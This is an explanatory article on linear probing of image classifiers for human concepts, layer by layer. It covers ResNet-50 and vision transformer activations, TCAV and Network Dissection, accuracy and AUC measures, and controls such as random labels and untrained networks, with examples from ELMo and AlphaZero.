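# Probing image classifiers for human concepts, layer by layer

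## Layers, activations and concepts

An image classifier is a program that takes the pixels of a picture and returns a label, such as "zebra" or "airliner". Almost all current ones are neural networks, which pass the picture through a series of layers. Each layer turns one array of numbers into another, and the last layer gives a score for every possible label. Training, rather than a programmer, sets the rules inside these layers, by adjusting millions of weights until the labels come out right on a large collection of examples. The usual collection is ImageNet, which has 1.2 million images in 1,000 classes. Anyone with a copy of the network can print every number it computes for a picture, but the numbers have no names, and looking at them won't show whether any of them has to do with stripes.

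Researchers who probe a classifier for concepts first pick a property that people have a word for, such as striped, wheel or airplane. This literature calls such a property a concept. They collect some images that show it and some that don't, then check whether a linear probe, a very simple classifier, can tell the two groups apart using only the numbers that one layer outputs. Other researchers instead train a layer so that particular axes of it stand for chosen concepts. Both kinds of work go layer by layer, so they bear on a long-standing picture of these networks in which early layers, near the pixels, represent colours and edges, later ones represent textures and parts, and late layers, near the label, represent whole objects.

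### One photograph, layer by layer

ResNet-50, a much-studied convolutional network, receives a colour photograph of an airplane as a grid of 224 × 224 pixels, with three numbers at each pixel for red, green and blue.

The first layer has 64 filters. A filter is a small block of weights, here seven pixels by seven by three colours. The layer places the filter over one corner of the picture, multiplies each weight by the colour value beneath it, adds up the products and sets the sum to zero if it is negative. It then shifts the filter by two pixels and repeats the calculation, until it has covered the whole picture. The result is a grid of values, high wherever the picture matches the filter's pattern, which might be a slanting edge or a patch of blue. Each grid is called a channel, or a unit in many papers, so 64 filters give 64 channels. Because the weights are the same at every position,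 a filter that detects the edge of a wing detects it anywhere in the picture.

Next, a pooling layer shrinks the grid. In ResNets, as the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes them, this pooling layer keeps only the largest value in each 3 × 3 neighbourhood, again moving in steps of two. All later filters work like those in the first layer, except that their input is the previous layer's channels instead of three colours. A later filter can therefore respond to a combination of features, such as an edge with blue above it.

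As the image moves through the network, the grid gets coarser and the number of channels grows. The table combines the shapes that *Towards Image Understanding from Deep Compression without Decoding* (2018) lists for ResNet-50 with those that Alain and Bengio (2016) list in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. The last column is the product of each shape's dimensions.

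| Stage of ResNet-50 | Grid | Channels | Numbers per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | 224 × 224 | 3 | 150,528 |
| First group of layers | 56 × 56 | 256 | 802,816 |
| Second group | 28 × 28 | 512 | 401,408 |
| Third group | 14 × 14 | 1,024 | 200,704 |
| Fourth group | 7 × 7 | 2,048 | 100,352 |
| After average pooling | 1 × 1 | 2,048 | 2,048 |
| Class scores | – | – | 1,000 |

At the end, average pooling replaces each of the 2,048 channels with its mean, and the last layer computes a weighted sum of those means for each of the 1,000 classes. These sums are the class scores, or logits. The softmax function then turns them into probabilities. If the network classifies the image correctly, "airliner" has the highest probability.

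The numbers that a layer outputs for one image are that layer's activations. We can treat them as a single list, and so as one point in a space with one dimension for each entry. Our airplane image is a point in a space of 100,352 dimensions at the fourth group of layers, and a point in a different space at every other layer.

The receptive field of a value in a channel is the region of the photograph that can affect it, and it grows with depth. *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014) shows that a stack of two layers with 3 × 3 filters has a receptive field of 5 × 5 pixels, and a stack of three has 7 × 7, because each extra layer reaches one pixel further on every side. Receptive fields grow faster when layers move in steps of two. In ResNet-50, a value in the first layer depends on 7 × 7 pixels, a value after the first pooling on 11 × 11, and a value after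 the next 3 × 3 filter on 19 × 19. A single value that early can't depend on a whole airplane unless the airplane is tiny, but a first-layer channel can detect blue. Receptive field size alone therefore accounts for some of the "objects come late" pattern. The limit is looser for a probe on a whole layer because it can use all positions at once. For example, it can sum the blue over the grid, and a large total is some evidence of an airplane.

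The layers of a ResNet are grouped into blocks, and each block adds its result to its own input. In Alain and Bengio's notation, a block maps *x* to *x* + *r*(*x*). The shortcut that carries *x* forward to the sum is called a residual connection. Whatever *x* contained stays in the sum unless *r*(*x*) cancels it.

Vision transformers, the main alternative to convolutional networks, also use residual connections but differ in most other ways. A transformer cuts the photograph into square patches (196 of them in the model that *CFM* (2026) analyses) and turns each into a list of numbers, called a token. Every layer then updates all the tokens in two steps: self-attention, in which each token receives a weighted mixture of information from the others, and a small feedforward network that works on each token separately. The running sum of these updates is called the residual stream. *Naming the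 Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (2026) describes three differences that matter for concept methods: transformers have no stack of channels with a shared spatial geometry, they mix information from the whole photograph at every layer, and they make the prediction from one extra token, added for that purpose, instead of from pooled channels. The receptive-field argument therefore doesn't apply, because a token can draw on the entire photograph from the first layer on. Methods designed for channels don't transfer directly either. When the same paper applied its concept decomposition to a transformer, the maps it recovered looked more like general edge responses than like parts of objects.

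### Concepts as sets of images

Testing for "striped" requires a definition of "striped" that a computer can use. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, define the concept with a set of photographs of striped things and a contrasting set, such as random photographs. Neither set has to come from the classifier's training data, and the concept doesn't have to be one of the classifier's labels. Sometimes a few images are enough. For the class "dumbbell", Kim and colleagues collected 30 pictures per concept from a search engine, which were enough to identify "arms" as the concept that mattered most.

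This is very convenient, and it has a price. A set of images stands for everything its members have in common, whether or not the researcher had that in mind. When Kim and colleagues derived a direction from pictures of "CEO" and sorted images of stripes by it, the top three were pinstripes, presumably because of the suits and ties. The contrasting set matters just as much. Set against random photographs, "striped" may come out as little more than "has a texture", which is why they also contrast striped images with dotted and meshed ones. Aslam, Chattha and colleagues (2026), in *E-TCAV*, similarly define "necktie" by celebrity portraits with a necktie against portraits without one, where random photographs as the contrast would have let "face" stand in for "necktie". (Even then "man" probably remains tangled up with "necktie".)

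Most studies draw their examples from a few labelled collections. The broadest is Broden, which Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) assembled from five earlier datasets for *Network Dissection*. It covers 468 scenes, 584 objects, 234 parts, 32 materials, 47 textures and 11 colours. (These counts add up to 1,376, but the paper's illustration of its method mentions 1,197 segmentation tasks.) Scenes and textures are labelled for the full image, while most other labels apply to individual pixels. One pixel can have several labels, so a black pixel on a cat's left front leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black". The pixel labels let researchers study where in an image a channel is active, as well as whether it is active. The number of examples varies widely by category, with an average of 59,250 sample images per colour and 38 per scene, so a difference between colours and scenes in some layer may be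 partly due to the number of examples.

MS COCO is a collection of everyday photographs with bounding boxes around objects. In *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020) treat each of its 80 object categories as a concept and crop the objects out along their boxes. Cropping removes much of the surroundings, but a rectangle around an airplane still has sky in its corners. In the second layer of their network, the images that scored highest for "airplane" generally showed a white or grey object on a blue background.

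The third common source, Caltech-UCSD Birds (CUB), consists of bird photographs labelled with attributes such as wing colour. It is often used to test concept bottleneck models, which have a layer where each neuron represents one named concept. *From Neural Activations to Concepts*, a survey of the field by Lee, Lanza and Wermter (2023), gives wing colour as its example of such a concept.

### What a straight line can separate

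Suppose a layer produced only two activations, *a*₁ and *a*₂, for each image. We could then plot each image as a point, with *a*₁ on the horizontal axis and *a*₂ on the vertical axis, using red for striped images and black for the others. If a straight line can separate all the red points from all the black ones, the two groups are linearly separable. A linear probe defines such a line. It computes *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + *b* and classifies the image as striped when the result is positive. The concept vector is the direction perpendicular to the line, pointing towards the red side. With more than two activations, the line becomes a flat surface called a hyperplane, and everything else stays the same.

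If the red dots are clumped in the middle of the sheet and the black dots form a ring around them, no position of the ruler separates the two groups, though a circle would separate them perfectly. The dots' positions still contain the information needed to tell the groups apart, but a straight line can't extract it.

Alain and Bengio stress the difference between how much information a layer contains and how easily a linear classifier can use it. The data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, says that if *Z* depends on *X* only through *Y*, then *Z* cannot carry more information about *X* than *Y* does: *I*(*X*;*Z*) ≤ *I*(*X*;*Y*). Layers form such a chain, so a late layer cannot contain more information about the photograph than an early one, and the pixels contain all of it. Alain and Bengio compare a picture of a lion with a printout of the raw bytes of an image file.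 The printout holds more information, but only the picture would warn someone of danger. Layers can rearrange information into a form that a linear classifier can use, and they have to do so by the end, because the classifier's own last layer is linear. So when a concept becomes readable at some layer, it is because the format of the information has changed.

Separating points is much easier in a high-dimensional space than on paper. On paper, a straight line can separate any three dots by colour if they don't all lie on one line, but it can't always separate four (for example, when opposite corners of a square share a colour and adjacent corners differ). In *d* dimensions, the corresponding limit is *d* + 1 points. With 100,352 dimensions and a few hundred images, some hyperplane will almost certainly separate the striped images from the rest, even if the "striped" labels were assigned at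 random. In *Probing the Probes* (2025), the probes perfectly separated the training images for all 148 concepts tested. A concept therefore counts as linearly recoverable only if the probe predicts it on unseen images, and does so clearly better than suitable controls.

### Three questions

It is easy to slide from "the probe finds airplanes in layer 16" to "the classifier recognises airplanes in layer 16, by combining the wings it found in layer 10". That sentence answers three separate questions:

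- Is the concept readable at this layer?
- Does the classifier use it to reach its label?
- Did the network build it from concepts in earlier layers?

A probe shows only whether the concept can be read from the activations. Because researchers train it separately from the network, it may rely on a correlation between activations and concept that plays no part in the network's own computation, as Lee and colleagues point out. A linear probe can also miss a concept that the network uses, since later layers are nonlinear and could use a concept laid out like the clump and the ring.

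The order in which concepts become readable does not show that the network builds later ones from earlier ones. If "blue" is readable early and "airplane" only late, the network may be making airplanes out of colours and shapes, but the result would look the same if the late layers did not use "blue" at all. Residual connections make the order even harder to interpret. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) notes that high probe accuracy at a layer may come from information encoded many layers earlier and carried forward, so the layer where a probe does best need not be the one where the concept formed.

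### A short chronology

Alain and Bengio introduced linear probes in 2016 to measure how suitable each layer is for classification. In 2017, Network Dissection matched single channels with the pixel labels of Broden. Kim and colleagues presented TCAV in 2018, which tests whether a class score rises when the activations move along a concept vector. In 2020, Chen and colleagues introduced concept whitening, which trains a layer to align its axes with concepts.

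Much of the work from 2025 and 2026 examines how reliable these tools are. *FastCAV* (2025) reduces the computation needed to find concept vectors. *GCAV* (2025) combines the vectors from different layers into one because they are inconsistent. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) shows that drawing a new set of random images changes both the vector and the score. *α-TCAV* (2026) traces some of the instability to the all-or-nothing way TCAV counts images.

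Other papers address which layer to probe. Aslam and colleagues propose using the layer just before the class scores to represent the last few layers. In *Layer by layer, module by module*, Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues (2026) attribute the weaker results of deep layers in vision transformers mainly to test images that differ from the training data. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026), also on vision transformers, recommends choosing the layer and the component within it together. *ConEx* (2026) finds that the choice of layer matters more in transformers than in convolutional networks, though it compared the first, middle and last layers of a transformer with only the last three of a convolutional network.

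## Training a linear probe on each layer

A researcher can find where "striped" is linearly recoverable in a trained ResNet-50 by training one logistic regression per layer to distinguish striped photographs from others using that layer's activations. The network's weights stay frozen while the probes train. Alain and Bengio therefore compare probes to thermometers that measure the temperature in many places at once.

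### Fitting and testing one probe

The researcher runs every photograph through the network once and saves the activations of the chosen layer. Reusing the saved activations saves a lot of time. Alain and Bengio could run about 100 images per second through ResNet-50, but they could train a probe on 6,000 per second once the activations were on disk.

Call the saved activations of one image **z**. Logistic regression turns them into a probability that the image is striped:

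*p* = σ(**w** · **z** + *b*), where σ(*t*) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*t*))

Here **w** holds one weight per activation and *b* is a constant. The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and σ(0) is 0.5. The probe classifies an image as striped when *p* is above 0.5. The vector **w** points along the concept vector.

Training looks for the **w** and *b* with the lowest cross-entropy loss, which *Probing the Probes* writes as

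*L* = −(mean of log *p* over the positive images) − (mean of log(1 − *p*) over the negative images)

A striped image with *p* = 0.9 adds 0.11 to the sum in the first mean, and one with *p* = 0.1 adds 2.3, so confident mistakes increase the loss the most. The loss is convex, so training can't get stuck in a poor local minimum.

When the probe separates the training images perfectly, doubling all the weights always lowers the loss, so the weights grow without limit. Only the direction of **w** is then meaningful, and it depends on the training algorithm. *Probing the Probes* explains that plain stochastic gradient descent tends towards the hyperplane that leaves the widest gap between the two groups, while Adam, a popular variant, tends towards a quite different one. Many researchers add a penalty on large weights (regularisation), which gives the loss a minimum at finite weights. The penalty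 can be on the squares of the weights (L2) or on their absolute values (L1). L1 pushes many weights to exactly zero.

Researchers then test the probe on images it has not seen. *Probing the Probes* trained each probe on a late layer of ResNet-50, using 50 positive and 50 negative images. The probes had perfect accuracy on those images but averaged 81% on 200 new images per concept. Kim and colleagues also measured accuracy on a held-out set, one third the size of the training set.

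The researcher repeats this process at every layer, using the same training and test images. Plotting the results against depth gives the layer curve for "striped".

### What to do with the positions

A convolutional layer outputs a grid of numbers for each channel, but logistic regression takes a single list as input. There are several ways to convert the grids into a list, and each biases the curve of probe accuracy across layers differently.

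Kim and colleagues flatten the layer's width × height × channels values into one long list, and the probe learns a separate weight for each value. This discards no information, but the probe has to learn to recognise stripes separately at every position. If the training photographs mostly show stripes in the centre, the weights for the corners will be close to arbitrary. The list is also longest in the early layers, where a probe can most easily overfit the training set.

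Averaging each channel over its grid gives one number per channel. For a linear probe, this amounts to using the same weights at every position, because scoring the average gives the same result as averaging the scores:

**w** · (mean of **z**ₚ over positions *p*) + *b* = mean of (**w** · **z**ₚ + *b*) over positions *p*

Here **z**ₚ is the list of channel values at position *p*. The probe can now recognise stripes anywhere, but it can't use where things are in relation to each other. Small objects suffer too: a wheel that fills one position in a 7 × 7 grid contributes only 1/49 of the average. Taking each channel's maximum instead avoids that. *CFM* gives its probe both the maximum and the mean over the 196 patches of a vision transformer. Dropping the means left accuracy on ImageNet unchanged and reduced it by only 0.4% on Places365, a collection of scenes. (That probe predicts class labels,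 and its inputs are features that a separate method extracted from the transformer.)

Each position can also serve as a separate example, labeled by whether the concept is present there. This requires pixel labels like those in Broden. It also makes the results depend on the size of the receptive field, so a low score for "airplane" at an early layer may just mean that the receptive field was too small to contain the airplane.

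| Method | Probe inputs, first group of ResNet-50 | Probe inputs, fourth group | Effect on the layer curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flatten | 802,816 | 100,352 | Early probes overfit more easily |
| Average over positions | 256 | 2,048 | Late probes have more inputs, and early layers lose fine layout |
| Each position separately | 256 at each of 3,136 positions | 2,048 at each of 49 positions | Early probes see less of the photograph |

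Alain and Bengio also tried random subsets of activations, keeping 1,000 at each of 17 places in Inception v3, another ImageNet classifier. This gives every probe the same number of inputs, but 1,000 is 25% of a layer with 4,000 activations and about 0.2% of one with 426,320. They concede they found no simple, fair solution.

I don't think one choice is best for every concept. Averaging over positions seems sensible for a texture, which can be anywhere in the image, but it discards the spatial arrangement that defines "sky above water". At a late layer of ResNet-50, *Probing the Probes* found that probes that ignore position, or are trained with the concept's location, generally match the intended concept better than probes on flattened activations. A layer curve is more convincing if it keeps its shape under two of these methods.

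### Accuracy, AUC and average precision

Accuracy is the share of test images that the probe classifies correctly. It can be misleadingly high when one answer is much more common than the other. *On the Performance of Concept Probing* (de Sousa Ribeiro, Leote and Leite, 2025) reports that 289 of the CUB bird photographs have the label "needle-shaped bill" and 11,499 do not. A probe that answers "no" to every photograph would be 97.5% accurate without having learned anything. On a balanced test set, with as many positive as negative images, it would score 50%, which is why most studies balance their sets. Balancing the training set matters too, because otherwise the probe can lower its loss by defaulting to the more common answer.

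Two other measures use the probe's scores without fixing a threshold. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen positive image scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1, regardless of the proportion of positive images in the test set. AUC is useful for layer curves because a probe may rank the images well at some layer but have its threshold in the wrong place, which lowers accuracy but doesn't affect AUC.

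Average precision also uses the ranking. We go down the list from the highest score, record the share of images so far that are positive each time we reach a positive image, and average those shares. Suppose five images are ranked positive, negative, negative, positive, negative. The shares at the two positives are 1/1 and 2/4, so average precision is 0.75. The first positive ranks above all three negatives and the second ranks above one, so 4 of the 6 positive-negative pairs are in the right order and AUC is 0.67.

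Unlike AUC, average precision depends heavily on how rare the concept is. A random ranking scores roughly the share of positives, which is 2.5% for needle-shaped bills. A probe might find 90% of these bills and wrongly flag 10% of the other birds. On a balanced set, nine in ten of its flags would be correct. On all of CUB, it would flag about 260 photographs correctly and 1,150 wrongly, so fewer than one in five flags would be correct. This lowers average precision but leaves AUC unchanged. A rare and a common concept will therefore have different average precision even if the network represents both equally well, so their curves are comparable only when both are measured with the same proportion of positives.

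Small test sets add noise to all of these measures. With 100 test images, an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of four percentage points, so a two-point rise from one layer to the next could easily be due to chance.

### How accuracy can rise when information cannot

Probes are often more accurate at later layers, even though no layer can add information about the photograph. A small example shows how both can be true.

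Suppose a layer outputs two numbers, *a* and *b*. *a* is 1 if the left wing of an airplane is visible and 0 otherwise, and *b* is the same for the right wing. The concept is "exactly one wing visible". The next layer computes *h*₁ = ReLU(*a* + *b*) and *h*₂ = ReLU(*a* + *b* − 1), where ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero.

| *a* | *b* | Exactly one wing? | *h*₁ | *h*₂ | *h*₁ − 2*h*₂ |
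|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | no | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | yes | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | yes | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | no | 2 | 1 | 0 |

A linear probe on (*a*, *b*) computes *w*₁*a* + *w*₂*b* + *c* and outputs "yes" when the result is positive. Getting all four cases right requires *w*₁ + *c* > 0 and *w*₂ + *c* > 0 for the two cases with one visible wing. Adding these gives *w*₁ + *w*₂ + 2*c* > 0. The other two cases require *c* ≤ 0 and *w*₁ + *w*₂ + *c* ≤ 0, which add up to *w*₁ + *w*₂ + 2*c* ≤ 0. These two results contradict each other, so a linear probe can get at most three of the four cases right. The score *a* + *b* − 0.5 gets three right and fails only when both wings are visible.

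(Logistic regression would do even worse. If the four cases are equally common, the lowest loss comes from setting all the weights to zero and giving every case a probability of 0.5, which is no better than guessing.)

One layer later, the score *h*₁ − 2*h*₂ is 1 for both "yes" cases and 0 for both "no" cases, so a threshold of 0.5 separates them and the best possible accuracy rises from 75% to 100%.

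The later layer carries less information than the earlier one. With four equally common cases, (*a*, *b*) carries two bits. The later layer maps "only left" and "only right" to the same point, (1, 0), so it carries 1.5 bits. It no longer shows which wing is visible when only one is, but the concept doesn't depend on that, and both layers carry one bit about the concept. A probe for "left wing visible" would become less accurate, going from perfect at the earlier layer to at most three out of four correct at the later one.

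De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues describe probing as a way to estimate the mutual information between a representation and a concept, with higher accuracy implying more information. That interpretation fails in this example because accuracy rises while the information about the concept stays the same. A probe with its own hidden layer could compute *h*₁ and *h*₂ and find the concept from (*a*, *b*), but it would then be hard to distinguish the network's computation from the probe's.

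### Alain and Bengio's probes

The probes that Alain and Bengio introduced in 2016 predicted the network's own class labels, such as "airliner", rather than separate concepts. At layer *k* the probe computes softmax(*W***h**ₖ + **b**), where **h**ₖ is the layer's activations and *W* has one row of weights for each class. The probe is the same kind of classifier as the network's final layer, but it is attached to an earlier layer.

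They began with a small convolutional network for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. When the network's weights were still random, the probes' test error fell from 8% at the input to 2% deeper in the network, with the largest improvement at the first ReLU. So a probe can do well on an untrained layer, and a good score alone is not evidence that training made the layer represent the digits. Control tasks, which train the same kind of probe on arbitrary labels, address the related worry that the probe itself learns the task. After training, the error fell at every step through the network except for one small rise.

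The ResNet-50 experiment used a network already trained on ImageNet, with each channel averaged over its positions and a probe placed after each of the 16 residual blocks. With 1,000 classes, random guessing would be wrong 99.9% of the time.

| Group of blocks | Channels | Error after first block | Error after last block |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (3 blocks) | 256 | 94% | 88% |
| Second (4 blocks) | 512 | 87% | 76% |
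| Third (6 blocks) | 1,024 | 77% | 51% |
| Fourth (3 blocks) | 2,048 | 41% | 31% |

The probe trained on the photograph itself had an error of 99%. If the researchers averaged over positions there too, this probe had only three inputs, the mean red, green and blue values, so the result is weak evidence of how well a linear classifier could do with all the pixels.

The error falls after every block except one, where it rises from 76% to 77%. The larger number of channels can't explain most of the late probes' lower error. Within the third group, the error drops by 26 points while the number of channels stays at 1,024, and at the start of the second and third groups, the number of channels doubles with hardly any change in error. The extra channels may have helped at the start of the fourth group, where the error drops by ten points at once.

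Alain and Bengio probed Inception v3 at four points during two weeks of training. At first every probe had an error of about 100%. The errors fell during training, and by the end they decreased smoothly with depth. Inception v3 also has an auxiliary branch, a second classifier partway through the network that helps to train it. Alain and Bengio suspected that this branch might learn faster than the main one, and it was slightly ahead.

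They also used probes to diagnose a fault in a deliberately impractical network they built for MNIST, with 128 fully connected layers and a shortcut around the first half. The shortcut made the network trainable, and its loss looked fine, but the probes showed that no useful signal was passing through the first 64 layers.

Alain and Bengio were surprised by how regularly the error fell with depth, since the training loss directly constrains only the last layer. But class labels are a special case, because the network has to make them linearly separable by the last layer. It has no such reason to separate "blue" or "striped" images from others. Alain and Bengio note that the same probes could predict other labels, and Kim and colleagues later took that step.

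Konz, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) compared the two kinds of label directly in *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data*. They probed ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, for two concepts, using balanced sets. Accuracy for "snake", which consisted of 17 ImageNet classes, rose steadily with depth, as in Alain and Bengio's results. The other concept, "high-low frequency", is a border between a finely patterned area and a smooth one, such as fur against a plain wall. Its accuracy was highest in the middle of the network and lower at both ends. Konz and colleagues suggest that accuracy for "snake" keeps rising because the network trained on those classes. The evidence for the "high-low frequency" curve is weaker because its test set had only 20 images, so each image changed accuracy by five percentage points, although the researchers averaged the results over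 five networks.

### How the training data affect the probe

Every new concept needs its own labelled images, and getting them is usually the most demanding part of probing. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) adds that probes can find only concepts that researchers have already thought of and defined well enough to label. People relied largely on untested rules of thumb for how many images are enough and how carefully to label them until de Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues tested both.

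The researchers probed eight networks trained on six datasets: ImageNet, clothing, scenes, CUB birds, German traffic signs and synthetic drawings of trains. For each dataset they chose 10 or 11 concepts, such as "furry", "hooded" or "yellow belly". They compared five kinds of probe: two linear ones (logistic regression and ridge, which has an L2 penalty), a set of decision trees, a small neural network, and a "mapping network" that selects its inputs from several layers. Each result is an average over five repetitions with different balanced sets. The probes trained on 500 images where that many were available, except in experiments that varied the amount of data.

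Their baseline, a linear model trained directly on the images, helps in interpreting a curve of probe accuracy by layer. It predicted the train concepts with 52% accuracy, barely above chance, but reached 84% for the traffic signs, where concepts like "blue" are close to the pixels. A probe accuracy of 84% would therefore be well above the baseline for the trains but no improvement on it for the signs.

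For concepts relevant to the network's task, accuracy grew quickly with the number of training images and began to level off at around 200. With 250 images, the probes for these concepts reached on average 97.3% of their best accuracy. Irrelevant concepts, such as whether the pole of a traffic sign is visible, needed more images and still gave clearly worse results. This comparison comes only from the traffic sign and train datasets, because de Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues treated all the concepts in the other four datasets as relevant.

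I would be careful about applying the figure of 250 to a whole layer curve. In the ResNets, they probed only the last of the four groups of layers, because the earlier ones did not yet seem to capture the concepts, and in the vision transformer only the last block. An early layer may need many more images, especially if the probe takes flattened activations. In that case the curve would rise with depth partly because the early probes hadn't had enough data. Plotting curves for two or three training-set sizes would show whether this is happening. (In *Concept Probing* (2025), the same three researchers propose a way to choose the layer automatically.)

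De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues retrained the sign and train networks at different sizes, keeping only versions whose test accuracy stayed within 1.5% of the original. The largest networks raised probe accuracy by 1.8% on average, despite having many more activations. Shrinking the small train networks lowered it by 3.9%, perhaps because smaller layers encode information in ways that are harder to read. In the same two settings, training the probe on images the network had already trained on did not significantly change the results. Reusing those images could therefore help when data is scarce, though test accuracy wouldn't reveal every possible side effect.

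The penalised probes (ridge and the mapping network) did best on average, and the mapping network significantly outperformed all the others on seven of the eight networks. However, it can't show how performance changes from layer to layer, because it mixes layers.

Wrong labels do more harm when the errors are consistent. When de Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues flipped 20% of the training labels at random, accuracy fell by 9.3% relative to its level with clean labels, and it fell much further when they flipped more than 30%. They then checked the original CUB labels by hand for the attributes they used, counting an attribute as present only if it was visible in the photograph. They found that 18.2% of the labels were wrong, nearly always because an attribute was labeled as present but wasn't visible. Of the 271 birds labeled "blue belly", 130 had no blue belly in view. Training on the original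 labels reduced accuracy by 13.1%, more than flipping 20% at random did, even though fewer labels were wrong.

Even when the labels are correct, the results can depend on where the images come from. *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022) ran Network Dissection on the same network with two collections of labelled photographs, ADE20k and Pascal. The method assigned very different concepts to 69 of the 123 strongly activated units depending on the collection. Konz and colleagues first trained linear probes on concepts from Broden, but these probes did not work well on arbitrary ImageNet photographs, so the researchers built their own datasets.

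## Separating what the network encodes from what the probe learns

A probe for "boat" may score well on a late layer of ResNet-50 even if the layer does not represent boats. The probe may have memorised arbitrary groupings, an untrained layer might have done just as well, or boats may be easy to recognise from the raw pixels. The probe may also be detecting water, which is in most photographs of boats. A low score is ambiguous too, because the layer may represent boats in a form that no hyperplane can separate from other images. Each possibility needs its own check, and correlated cues such as water are the hardest to rule out.

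### Random labels

The best-known check comes from research on language. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) studied probes on ELMo, an early language network. The probes used ELMo's activations for each word to predict which of 45 part-of-speech tags the word had.

For the control task, Hewitt and Liang drew a random tag for every distinct word and used it wherever the word occurred. If "boat" drew "adverb", it was an adverb in every sentence. Grammar is no help with such labels, so the probe has to identify each word and memorise its tag. Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

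selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | ELMo layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | First | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | First | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | First | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |
| Linear | Second | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

On real tags, the linear probe and the probe with 1,000 hidden units are almost equally accurate. But the larger probe learns random tags nearly as well as real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy on real tags is weak evidence that ELMo organises words by part of speech. Shrinking the hidden layer reliably widened the gap in accuracy between real and random tags, but dropout, a popular form of regularisation that switches off random inputs during training, did not.

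Measuring selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which layer looks best. ELMo's first layer is ahead by 0.6 points on accuracy, but its second is ahead by 5.4 points on selectivity. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes can identify individual words more easily in the first layer, which helps them predict real and random tags alike.

Other researchers dispute what the control measures. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need baselines but objects that the control task hardly resembles language. In real text "love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control always gives it the same tag, so the best a probe can do is memorise each word's tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether success on random tags is due to the probe alone, since the representation may make them easy to learn. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description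 Length* (2020) replaces selectivity with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. This number also reflects how hard the task is to learn.

Applying the control to images takes some care because Hewitt and Liang's version relies on the same words appearing in the training and test sentences, and photographs don't normally repeat. If every photograph gets its own random label, no probe can be expected to beat 50% on new ones. That test can catch errors such as duplicate images across the training and test sets, but it doesn't show what else the probe could have learned.

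The closest equivalent of a word is a class. Konz and colleagues built their "snake" concept from 17 ImageNet classes, so a suitable control would be a fake concept made of 17 classes chosen at random. A late layer has to separate all the classes, so a probe might learn the fake concept quite well. Only higher probe accuracy on "snake" than on the fake concept would suggest that the layer groups snakes together.

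### Random images, untrained networks and raw pixels

Researchers can also replace the concept images with random photographs and train the same probe to tell them from a second random set. Repeating this many times shows what results to expect when there is no concept at all. (TCAV's significance test uses random sets in this way.)

A permutation test keeps the images but shuffles their labels, retrains the probe and repeats. The p-value is roughly the share of shuffles that score at least as well as the true labels. With 1,197 concepts and a threshold of 0.05, about 60 would pass by chance even if the layer encoded none of them. A low p-value shows only that the two sets of images differ in some way the probe can detect, which could be lighting rather than the concept.

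Researchers can test what the architecture contributes by training the same probe on an untrained network, which has the same layers but random weights. Alain and Bengio's untrained digit network showed that the architecture can contribute a lot, because random filters followed by ReLU still produce many varied features. If a probe for "striped" reached 85% on a trained network and 80% on an untrained one, training would account for only five points. Hewitt and Liang treat this baseline as a complement to their own, which keeps the network unchanged but trains the probe on random labels.

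A probe on the raw input shows whether a concept was linearly readable before the network processed it. For de Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, this was largely true of traffic signs but not of drawings of trains. Outperforming the raw-input probe is not enough by itself, because a probe on an untrained network can do that too.

### Controls in a chess network

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) combined several of these controls in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*. AlphaZero learned chess only by playing against itself. Its network has 20 blocks, mostly residual, and each outputs 16,384 activations. Chess suits probing because a program can compute many concepts directly from the position. The researchers took many of their concepts from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine. They trained linear probes with an L1 penalty on up to 100,000 positions, for every block and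 at many points during AlphaZero's training.

The reported score for numerical concepts was *r*², which is 1 when the probe predicts every value perfectly and 0 when it does no better than always guessing the average. One control trained the probe on the board as the network receives it. Another trained it to predict a random number assigned to each position, to check that it couldn't fit arbitrary targets.

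The number of pieces each player has shows why the input control matters. Probes could predict it at every block, but they could also predict it from the input and at every stage of training, so their success isn't evidence of anything AlphaZero learned. Probes for Stockfish's overall evaluation of a position provide much better evidence. Their *r*² was very low early in training and began to rise substantially only after 16,000 steps. By 64,000 steps, it exceeded 0.75 after ten blocks. The architecture can't explain the rise because it stayed the same throughout training.

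The probe's target may not be exactly what the network represents. McGrath and colleagues looked at the positions where the evaluation predicted from AlphaZero's activations was furthest from Stockfish's. In all 12 positions where the prediction was too favourable to White, Black's queen could be captured. Stockfish's evaluation can leave out such captures because the engine's search handles them, whereas AlphaZero's network seems to take them into account. The activations apparently support an evaluation that is similar to Stockfish's but not the same.

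### Water instead of boats

A probe may rely on a cue that is correlated with the concept. For example, a probe that detects water instead of boats could pass every control described so far. It would also stay accurate on new photographs from the same collection, because most of those boats are on water too. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), an overview of interpretability research, is therefore too generous in treating high selectivity as a sign that a representation encodes the property.

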